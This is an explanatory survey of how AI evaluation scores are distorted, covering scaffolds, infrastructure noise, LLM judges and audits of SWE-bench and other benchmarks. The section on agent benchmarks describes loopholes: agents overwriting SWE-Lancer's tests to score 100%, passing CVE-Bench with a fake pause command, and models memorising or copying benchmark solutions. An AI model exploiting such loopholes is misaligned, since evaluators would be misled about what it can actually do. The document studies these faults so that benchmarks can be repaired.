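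Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap in scores of 6 percentage points between the settings with the least and most resources (p < 0.01). Many neighbouring models on leaderboards differ by less. According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), extra resources up to three times the specified amount mainly prevented accidental failures. Beyond that, they helped the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

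Extra resources make a test more accurate when they prevent accidental failures. When they let an agent solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, they change what the test measures, because a strict limit rewards solutions that use little memory. Strict and generous limits are both valid, but scores under one are not comparable with scores under the other. The makers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limit for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity, then looked for a reasonable limit that left the scores unchanged. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

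Evaluators also revise their own set-ups. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major change to the scaffold, the computing environment and the token limits on 12 February 2026. When Epoch AI reran important models, their scores rose significantly, and its main graph now leaves out the older results. Because three things changed at once, the rise doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed, but it does show that the earlier scores understated what the models could do.

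The new scaffold is a simple loop that shows the model its remaining token budget after each turn. It includes an editing tool in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, because many developers have adopted these styles. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, since the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks are faulty. The agents have no internet access, and Epoch AI deletes the later history of each project so that they cannot look up the human solution.

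### What it costs to check a score

The nine-benchmark study cost about $40,000. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected running it there to cost about $20,000. Foundations and Princeton University funded the project, and OpenAI gave credits for testing its own models. Few outsiders could repeat the whole study, but they can check parts of it using the run records the team published.

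Smaller experiments are affordable. The factorial experiment by Zhang and colleagues made 1,800 attempts at tasks for $215.79, or about 12 cents each. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) kept the cost of running its full set of data-science tasks to around $10 so that individuals could use it. It did this by using only four competitions, with small datasets and at most 20 minutes per attempt, so it covers much less than the nine benchmarks above.

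Testing every model in every scaffold, a factorial design, would best separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, but it is also the hardest design for outsiders to afford. According to Bulut, one run of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks can cost hundreds of dollars. At $300 a run, testing ten models in three scaffolds, three times each, would take 90 runs and cost $27,000.

Bulut suggests adaptive testing, in which software picks each new task to match the agent's estimated ability. With 25 tasks, the estimated score was within 3.2 points of the full result on average. This is accurate enough to place a model roughly on a leaderboard, but not to separate models two points apart. The method also requires an estimate of each task's difficulty, which comes from full runs that others have already paid for.

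### Equal conditions or best performance

When all models are tested under identical conditions, a better scaffold can't explain a difference in scores. But the shared scaffold may suit some models and handicap others, as on Online Mind2Web. Adapting the conditions to each model, which evaluators call elicitation, shows more of what it can do. The scores then also depend on who did the adapting, how long they spent and whether they tuned the agent to the test. Even the interface between a program and the model can affect scores. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a model developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

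In the earlier example, model B wins if both models use scaffold 1, and model A wins if both use scaffold 2. If each model gets its better scaffold, model A wins 60 to 52. If we average over the scaffolds, model B wins 51 to 50. All four comparisons are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A company that already has a scaffold should test models in it. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous should care more about its best result, since a poor scaffold could hide the danger.

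Keeping the scaffold fixed is the easiest way to compare models. The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent for this, numbering each version and making general fixes but not tuning it for higher scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* takes the same approach with Terminus-2, which gives models a command line and no specialised tools.

Bulut's results offer some support for locking the scaffold. For 25 models, abilities estimated entirely from other scaffolds correlated at 0.95 with abilities in Terminus-2. A single scaffold therefore seems to rank a wide range of models in roughly the right order, but a small interaction between model and scaffold can reverse the order of models near the top.

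A factorial design, which runs every model in every scaffold, can measure the interaction between model and scaffold and show whether the models' ranking reverses when the scaffold changes. Zhang and colleagues consider two models in two scaffolds the minimum. The results apply only to the scaffolds tested, and there is no standard way to choose a representative set. Each pair also needs repeated runs, because with only one the interaction can't be separated from chance.

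Disclosing an agent's settings takes much less work than running experiments on them. Zhang and colleagues propose a card on which evaluators state, among other things, the tools, time limits, retry rules and how the software handles the agent's earlier steps. The shared format of Batzner and colleagues has fields for an agent's tools and computing environment, but it accepts records with missing settings so that older results can be included.

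Readers can learn from disclosure that two scores came from different scaffolds, but not what either model would have scored in the other's scaffold. For example, in October 2026 Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, listed a best SWE-bench Pro score of 61.5% under standard conditions and a best developer-reported score of 89.9%. These scores belong to different models, and Morph says the sets of tasks also differ, so the gap is not an estimate of the scaffold's effect.

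Epoch AI names both the model and the scaffold for each score on its Terminal-Bench page, but warns that some scaffolds adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator cannot see or correct.

Epoch AI now combines two of these approaches. It runs models in its own simple scaffold for comparison, and since February 2026 it has also included results from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If a model does much better in its developer's product, readers can see that the simple scaffold didn't bring out its best performance. But they can't tell how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the product unless someone also runs other models in that product.

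## Experiments on graders: people and language models as judges

Many agent tasks can be checked automatically, for example with hidden tests that show whether a bug is gone. A meeting summary or a reply to someone in distress can't be checked this way, so a person or a language model has to read and grade it.

People grade in several ways. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from recent computational linguistics conferences that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. About a quarter of the papers asked for yes-or-no judgements. Roughly a fifth used paired comparison (choosing the better of two answers), and similar shares used scales with labelled steps and numeric scores.

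Half of these papers also used an LLM judge, a language model that receives an answer with grading instructions and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the two main methods, comparing answers in pairs and scoring each answer separately. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Separate scoring needs fewer verdicts but can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to change more if the judge changes. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, covers a newer kind of judge that makes explicit checks before giving a verdict. Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models, so a judge's biases can affect more than test scores.

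### From votes to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn paired votes into a ranking. It gives each model a strength β, and the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a question. Software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

Suppose voters prefer A to B in 75 of 100 votes, and B to C in 60 of 100. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and their natural logarithms are 1.10 and 0.41. If we set C's strength to 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is about 1.50. The model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, although nobody has compared A with C.

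That prediction holds only if one number is enough to describe each model's strength. If people did compare A with C and split evenly, the formula would not fit the votes. The strengths are also relative, so the top model may still give bad answers.

### Can human evaluations be repeated?

Researchers usually treat human judgement as the gold standard and check automatic graders against it. In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries tried to find out how repeatable human evaluations are. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They set aside 61, including studies that needed medical specialists or would have cost over $2,000 in rater payments.

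Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the study. The team wrote to every paper's authors and got replies for 39% of the papers. Often a graduate student had moved on and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with complete details for 20 experiments from 15 papers (13% of the 116). They picked six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five, so they gave up on exact repetition and decided to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and then run it twice.

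Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, bring together 26 repeated experiments. They measure agreement with a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their mean, adjusted for small samples. They call a value up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. By these thresholds, 8 of the 26 experiments had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor. These are four of the most recent:

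| What people judged | Method | Raters in each study | Variation | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | Pick best and worst of four | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | Score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | Slider from 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | Yes or no | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

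In the readability study, the second group of raters scored every system 0.6 to 0.9 points lower but ranked the systems in the same order. In the slider study, one system went from best (90 points) to worst (46). Two other experiments, in which raters chose which of two texts was closer in meaning to the original, had good reproducibility.

Across all 26 experiments, variation averaged 16 when raters compared outputs and 23 when they judged each one separately. Larger groups of raters and simpler tasks also tended to give more repeatable results. With so few experiments, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the comparison format.

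For the scientific definitions, the original raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' outputs, while the second pair of raters found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. Belz and colleagues then gave the task to language models, which found errors in 25%, 35% and 85%, putting the systems in the same order as the original raters had. They think the original results are more likely to be right, but stress that the second pair may have been unusual raters. Agreement with a language model is also weak evidence if the model has its own biases.

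Reporting is still poor. Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 details that another team would need to repeat the work. The median paper gave seven, even when any brief mention counted. Only about half the papers included the raters' guidelines. Studies most often used three raters, and no team calculated in advance how many answers it needed to grade.

### How far LLM judges agree with people

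In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, according to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026). But two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each call 80% of answers good. If their grades were unrelated, they would still agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of only 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

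Current judges show the same gap. For 21 judge models from nine providers, including leading models of April 2026, kappa was 33 to 41 points below simple agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. A judge's rank also changed by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another.

A fine scale can suggest more precision than a judge has. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed only three distinct levels (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10), so a difference between 7 and 9 meant little.

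In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) list three common biases in language model judges: favouring the answer that comes first (position bias), favouring longer answers, and favouring answers from the judge's own model family. They cite 5 to 15 percentage points for position bias, from the 2023 experiments. An evaluator can detect position bias by presenting each pair in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes.

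Self-preference is harder to measure, since a judge may rate its own family's answers highly simply because they are better. One check is to compare its scores with other judges' scores for the same answers. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of mental-health benchmarks, includes the data for a rough comparison. Eight judges scored replies by three models and by people to 100 requests for advice.

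All eight judges gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest score for empathy, though only two of them were Gemini models. GPT-5 scored it 0.66 points above GPT-4.1 on a five-point scale, while the two Gemini judges scored it only 0.13 points above. The two Llama judges were the only ones to rank Llama 3.3 above GPT-4.1, by 0.02 points or less. These scores show little sign of self-preference, but several judges gave all three models nearly full marks, so a preference would have been hard to detect.

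Every judge also ranked the human replies last for empathy. The judges may share a preference for text written by language models, or the human replies may have been less empathetic. We can't tell which from the judges' scores alone, and adding more judges of the same kind would not help.

### When the judge is withdrawn

Sprigler and colleagues tried to reproduce three mental-health benchmarks. One of them, MentalChat16K, originally used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro as judges, but neither was still available. The researchers replaced these judges with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the successors their providers recommended. The new judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure for answers that Sprigler and colleagues describe as identical. Scores for empathy and active listening fell most, while safety scores changed less.

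They also mention that six of 2,000 answers could not be generated, which suggests that they produced at least some new answers. If so, part of the fall may come from differences in the answers. A cleaner comparison is between two available judges that graded the same answers with the same instructions. For overall quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model Samantha-v1.11 an average of 2.72 out of 10, and Llama 3.3 gave it 7.65. But Llama gave GPT-4.1 a lower score than Gemini did (8.58 against 9.29), so it was not simply more generous.

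If a standard required a score of at least 7 from a named judge, Samantha-v1.11 would pass with Llama as the judge and fail by a wide margin with Gemini. If the provider withdrew the named judge, nobody could test new products against the old threshold, and using its successor would change the requirement without anyone deciding to change it. A standard that named no judge would let companies pick a lenient one.

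The regulator could run both judges on the same answers before the old one becomes unavailable and measure the difference in their scores. But a single conversion between the scores would not be enough, because the difference varies across measures and models.

Rankings were more stable than scores. The best and worst models mostly kept their places whichever judges Sprigler and colleagues used, although GPT-4.1 ranked fourth under Gemini and eighth under Llama. Replacing the judges also had less effect on another benchmark, CounselBench, where most scores changed by less than 0.05. A standard could therefore require a product to do at least as well as a reference system under the same judge. Results for products close to the reference system would still depend on the choice of judge.

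Another option is to specify a judge whose weights anyone can download and keep. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, report that models trained to judge often do better than larger general models prompted to judge. An archived judge stays available, but it eventually has to grade models much more capable than itself.

Human panels have a similar problem. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to judge models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group would produce different numbers. Over time, the organisers also lose access to the original experts, so they can't add newer models without repeating the whole study.

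### When competent raters disagree

Graders can also disagree without either being mistaken, because two competent people can want different things from an answer. One counsellor may prefer a reply that offers practical steps, and another may prefer one that mainly acknowledges what the person has said.

Suppose 70% of counsellors prefer reply A and 30% prefer reply B. Two counsellors picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. A judge that always picks A, the majority view, agrees with 70% of counsellors, so it agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. This is one reason why human-level agreement doesn't prove that a judge grades as well as a person.

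Adding up pairwise votes can hide a disagreement between groups of voters. If half the voters prefer model A 90% of the time and the other half prefer model B 90% of the time, the total splits 50–50 and the Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal strength. More votes would only make that result look more certain.

Low agreement can also mean that the instructions were unclear, and Mei and colleagues point out that the usual agreement statistics don't separate the two causes. About 30% of the papers they read described how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote or averaging. Both are reasonable ways to correct slips, but they erase minority views. An evaluator can instead publish the spread of grades or report results separately for different groups of raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) takes a related approach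 by including the raters in the statistical model.

### Rubrics and checks against people

A detailed rubric gives every grader the same criteria. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), three researchers and several language models shared one to grade 40 automatically written literature surveys. Average agreement was above 0.80 among the people, among the models, and between the two groups. This is a good result, though the researchers all had similar academic backgrounds.

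RAND tested automatic graders that used rubrics to score open-ended answers and found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. The best one did about as well as a small group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. That accuracy may be enough to compare early versions of a product, but not leading models with similar scores.

A rubric also determines what the test measures, so two teams with equally careful rubrics can rank models differently. Sprigler and colleagues compared three similar-sounding measures from different benchmarks and found that Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct ranked fifth of ten for specificity, second for relevance and third for active listening. They conclude that definitions caused more of the disagreement between benchmarks than the models did.

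Evaluators can check a judge against a sample of human grades. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) did this with 40 attempts to reproduce published research, each graded by an author of the original study. The automatic grader gave the same score as the expert in 92% of cases when the agent only had to interpret existing results, but in 67% when the agent had to work from the paper alone, where the grader scored 0.6 points lower on average. These percentages are rough because the groups had only 12 and 15 cases. Still, a single agreement figure would have hidden that the grader was stricter than the experts on the harder work.

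### Correcting a judge with a few human grades

A judge with high agreement can still make serious errors in ranking models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by 15 points. Because it could overstate one model and understate another, its ranking of the two is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Ranking models two points apart with the same certainty would require agreement above 99%.

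The worst case is a judge weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and we use its answers as the answer key. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right plus 15 more. Since the questions are yes-or-no, a model gives the same answer as the judge whenever both are wrong. A therefore matches the judge on 80 + 15 = 95 questions and B on only 80 + 5 = 85, so the better model gets the lower score.

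Statistical correction uses a small set of human grades to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. If the judge grades N answers and people grade another n that the judge also grades, the corrected score is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

where s̃ is the judge's grade and s is the human grade (1 for good, 0 for bad). Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. On a further 200, it accepts 164 and people accept 148, so it is too generous by 8 points. The corrected score is 72%.

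The correction removes the bias but may not save any human work. If the judge and the people agree on 160 of those 200 answers, the corrected score has a standard error of about 3.1 points, the same as using the 200 human grades alone. A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative, which lowers the error to 2.8 points. With this version, the 200 human grades and the judge's 10,000 grades together give the same precision as about 245 human grades alone.

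With unlimited judge grades, the best possible gain is a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it is grading, this factor cannot exceed two. However many automatic grades the evaluator collects, the method can at most halve the number of human grades needed. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

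Halving the cost of expert grading is still useful, and the limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model it grades. A judge that can run code or consult a reference answer may be able to grade work it could not have produced. But evaluators most want to test new leading models, and a more accurate judge may not exist for those. The judge's bias also differs between the models it grades, so evaluators need human grades for each new model.

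*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a different correction, based on how often a judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones. According to the paper, most existing evaluations treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it only roughly.

All these corrections move the judge's average towards the human raters' average. A panel that graded differently would produce a different corrected score, so an evaluator has to report who the raters were and how they were chosen.

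## Audits of benchmarks, tools and published scores

Experiments can show that a fault changes scores, but not how many of the benchmarks in use have it. To find out, researchers audit a collection of benchmarks, evaluation tools or published results, checking each against the same list of questions and counting the faults. Most audits stop there. To learn whether a fault also changed a conclusion, such as which model is best, somebody has to correct the fault and score the models again.

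### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark papers support their claims. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They then used GPT-4o mini to remove off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

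For every paper, a reviewer answered the same questions about what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. These are some of the results:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scoring at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Giving evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Reusing data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
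| Comparing models with people | 32.4% |
| Using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, including that of "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition.

Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Small differences between these percentages are therefore unreliable, but reviewer error is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%.

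A paper without statistics may still rank its models correctly, for instance if one leads by a wide margin on many questions. Bean and colleagues did not reanalyse the results, so we don't know how many of the other 84% of papers drew conclusions their data could not support.

"Measuring what Matters" makes eight recommendations to benchmark makers. They should define what they measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study models' mistakes, and justify the test's validity. Representative items can be hard to find in existing exams. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score does not show how well it handles larger ones.

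Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They approve of its clear definition and newly written questions. Its makers gave their own model a calculator because they wanted to test reasoning more than arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would build the calculation into the scoring, so that results don't depend on whether an evaluator supplies a calculator. They would also keep some questions secret and add an analysis of errors. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

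The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and the field has changed since 2024. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) compared new benchmarks from 2024 with those from the first eight months of 2026. The share of benchmarks that test agents rose by at least 15 percentage points, and the share that use a language model for scoring rose by at least 10. Both minimums hold even if up to 5% of the papers in each year did not belong in the sample.

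### Loopholes in agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks from known faults, earlier guidance and their own experience. Its two main requirements are what they call task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring indicates success if and only if the agent completed the task.

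They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten left out something that the checklist asks benchmark makers to report. Experiments then measured what some of the faults could do:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and doing nothing counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
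| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests that check their work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape | Share of correct programs overstated by 31 points |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark came out | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score by exploiting loopholes, not that any agent on a leaderboard did so. In τ-bench, an agent that correctly refuses to change a non-refundable ticket also passes, as it should. But an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than an agent that does nothing scores, so a result in that range is little evidence of skill. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures, by contrast, come from work that AI systems produced.

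Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers information from the delay. The scoring software looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by including the command where the database would never run it. This fault had inflated measured performance by 32.5 points.

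Zhu and colleagues cite research that added more thorough tests to SWE-bench Verified and found incorrect fixes that had passed the original ones. Such fixes had passed in about 5% of the tasks, and 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. A small share of faulty tasks can reorder a leaderboard when the scores are close.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Checking every answer by hand is expensive, so auditors look for suspicious items first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. On a sound item, stronger models are more likely to match the key. If the key is wrong, they are often less likely to match it. Land and Bikel extend the two-parameter formula of item response theory with a floor c and a ceiling d:

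P(match) = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and d is the probability that a very strong model matches the answer key. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the item if d = 0 fits better.

Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong label. Among all 874 flagged items, 81% had either a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. That 3% amounts to about 550 of some 18,000 unflagged items, not far below the roughly 710 faulty items that the method caught. GPT-5.4 made these judgements by combining assessments from several strong models, so mistakes that the models share could have gone undetected.

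In one benchmark, the preferred answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan wrongly says that women are expected to lead meetings. Other errors came from older datasets, such as GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, because the makers of new benchmarks assumed the old labels were correct. This is a risk for the 42.6% of benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review that reuse existing data.

The number of errors an audit finds also depends on the auditor. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the better one. It flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs and used three language models to check them. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence threshold for calling a label wrong.

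Errors can also affect many types of question without being frequent. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found suspect answers in 40 of the 55 types of question in a benchmark of medical calculations. This count doesn't measure what proportion of the answers were wrong. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven of their reviews.

Correcting a benchmark's errors changes the ranking of models more in some cases than in others. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a Kendall's τ of 0.90 between the rankings before and after labels were corrected in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, so about 95% of pairs of models kept their order. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tasks that turn questions into database queries, in which correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking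 of methods.

Wrong labels can also reveal that a model has learned a benchmark's answer key. Most reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models, agreed with 38% of the wrong labels that Land and Bikel detected. One leading reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78%. Its developers may have accidentally trained it on related data, or they may have tuned it to the benchmark. Land and Bikel say they cannot tell which from its answers alone.

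### Why errors matter most near the top

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items have a wrong key and every model fails them. If e is the share of faulty items and S is a model's score, the share of its failures that comes from the faults is

e/(1 − S)

If 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty and every model fails them, they account for 10% of the failures of a model that scores 50%. The other 90% are sound items it couldn't solve. The faulty items' share of failures rises to 25% for a model that scores 80% and to half for one that scores 90%. A model that scores 95% has solved every sound item, so all its remaining failures come from faulty ones.

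Faulty items also hide improvement. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty and two models fail all of them. A model that gets 96% of the sound items right scores 91.2%, and one that gets 98% right scores 93.1%. The second model makes half as many real mistakes, but its recorded failure rate is 6.9%, only slightly below the first model's 8.8%. Once a model has solved nearly all the sound items, it can gain many more marks only on the faulty ones, by guessing what a faulty test requires or by having memorised it.

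### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 remained. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

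OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests, for example, failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

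OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole set was lower, at 5 to 10%. A model with the best score of 80.9% fails about 95 tasks. If these included all 82 faulty ones, faults would account for 86% of its failures.

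GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one, it mentioned a setting that the task required but did not describe, and correctly placed it in a later version of the software. Vals AI's September 2026 list includes models scoring 96 to 97%. A model scoring 96% fails only 20 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty. It may have remembered the original solutions or guessed the hidden requirements, or some of the tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers thought.

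OpenAI also tested directly whether models had memorised the tasks. It used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for details that could only have come from training. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so another model checked that its questions had not revealed too much. These tests show that the models had seen some of the material in training, but OpenAI did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

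### The recommended replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, while five engineers reviewed each task separately. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

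Other audits reached different figures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, covers the whole set and judges 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, checked 30 random tasks by asking a language model whether each solution really worked.

| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What it counted | Result |
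|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| Datacurve | Correct solutions that the tests reject | 24% |
| Datacurve | Wrong solutions that the tests accept | 8.5% |

The audits disagree partly about what to count. OpenAI included tasks whose tests were too lenient, while the LessWrong audit counted only tasks that a model could not reasonably solve. OpenAI also reviewed in depth only the tasks that its filter had picked out, so its totals leave out any faults the filter missed.

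Datacurve's rates allow a rough estimate of the effect on scores. If p is the true share of tasks a model solves, its expected score is

S = p(1 − 0.24) + (1 − p)(0.085)

Two models that correctly solve 80% and 90% of the tasks would score about 62.5% and 69.3%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to under 7, but the order stays the same. A perfect model would score 76%, below the best published score of 80.3%, so the error rates from 30 tasks can't hold for every task and model. The order can change if the tests reject one model's correct solutions more often than another's.

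Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Contamination in open training data

Outsiders can rarely search a leading model's training data, but the developers of the Olmo 3 models published theirs. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample of the data from the first stage. They looked for exact copies of test items and for semantic duplicates, which are worded differently but train a model to solve the same problem.

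The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the training texts closest to each test item. A language model judged whether these were real duplicates, and a stronger model checked the matches. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The later training data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

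Developers usually check for contamination by searching for shared strings of words, which misses most semantic duplicates. The best single method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed 6.5% of the duplicates they had found for CodeForces, and all the methods together removed 0.6% of those for MBPP. *FLUX* (2026) describes a word-based search of about 62 million training documents that found only 243 overlapping with its nine benchmarks. Such a result shows that little wording was copied, but the training texts may still contain the same problems in other words.

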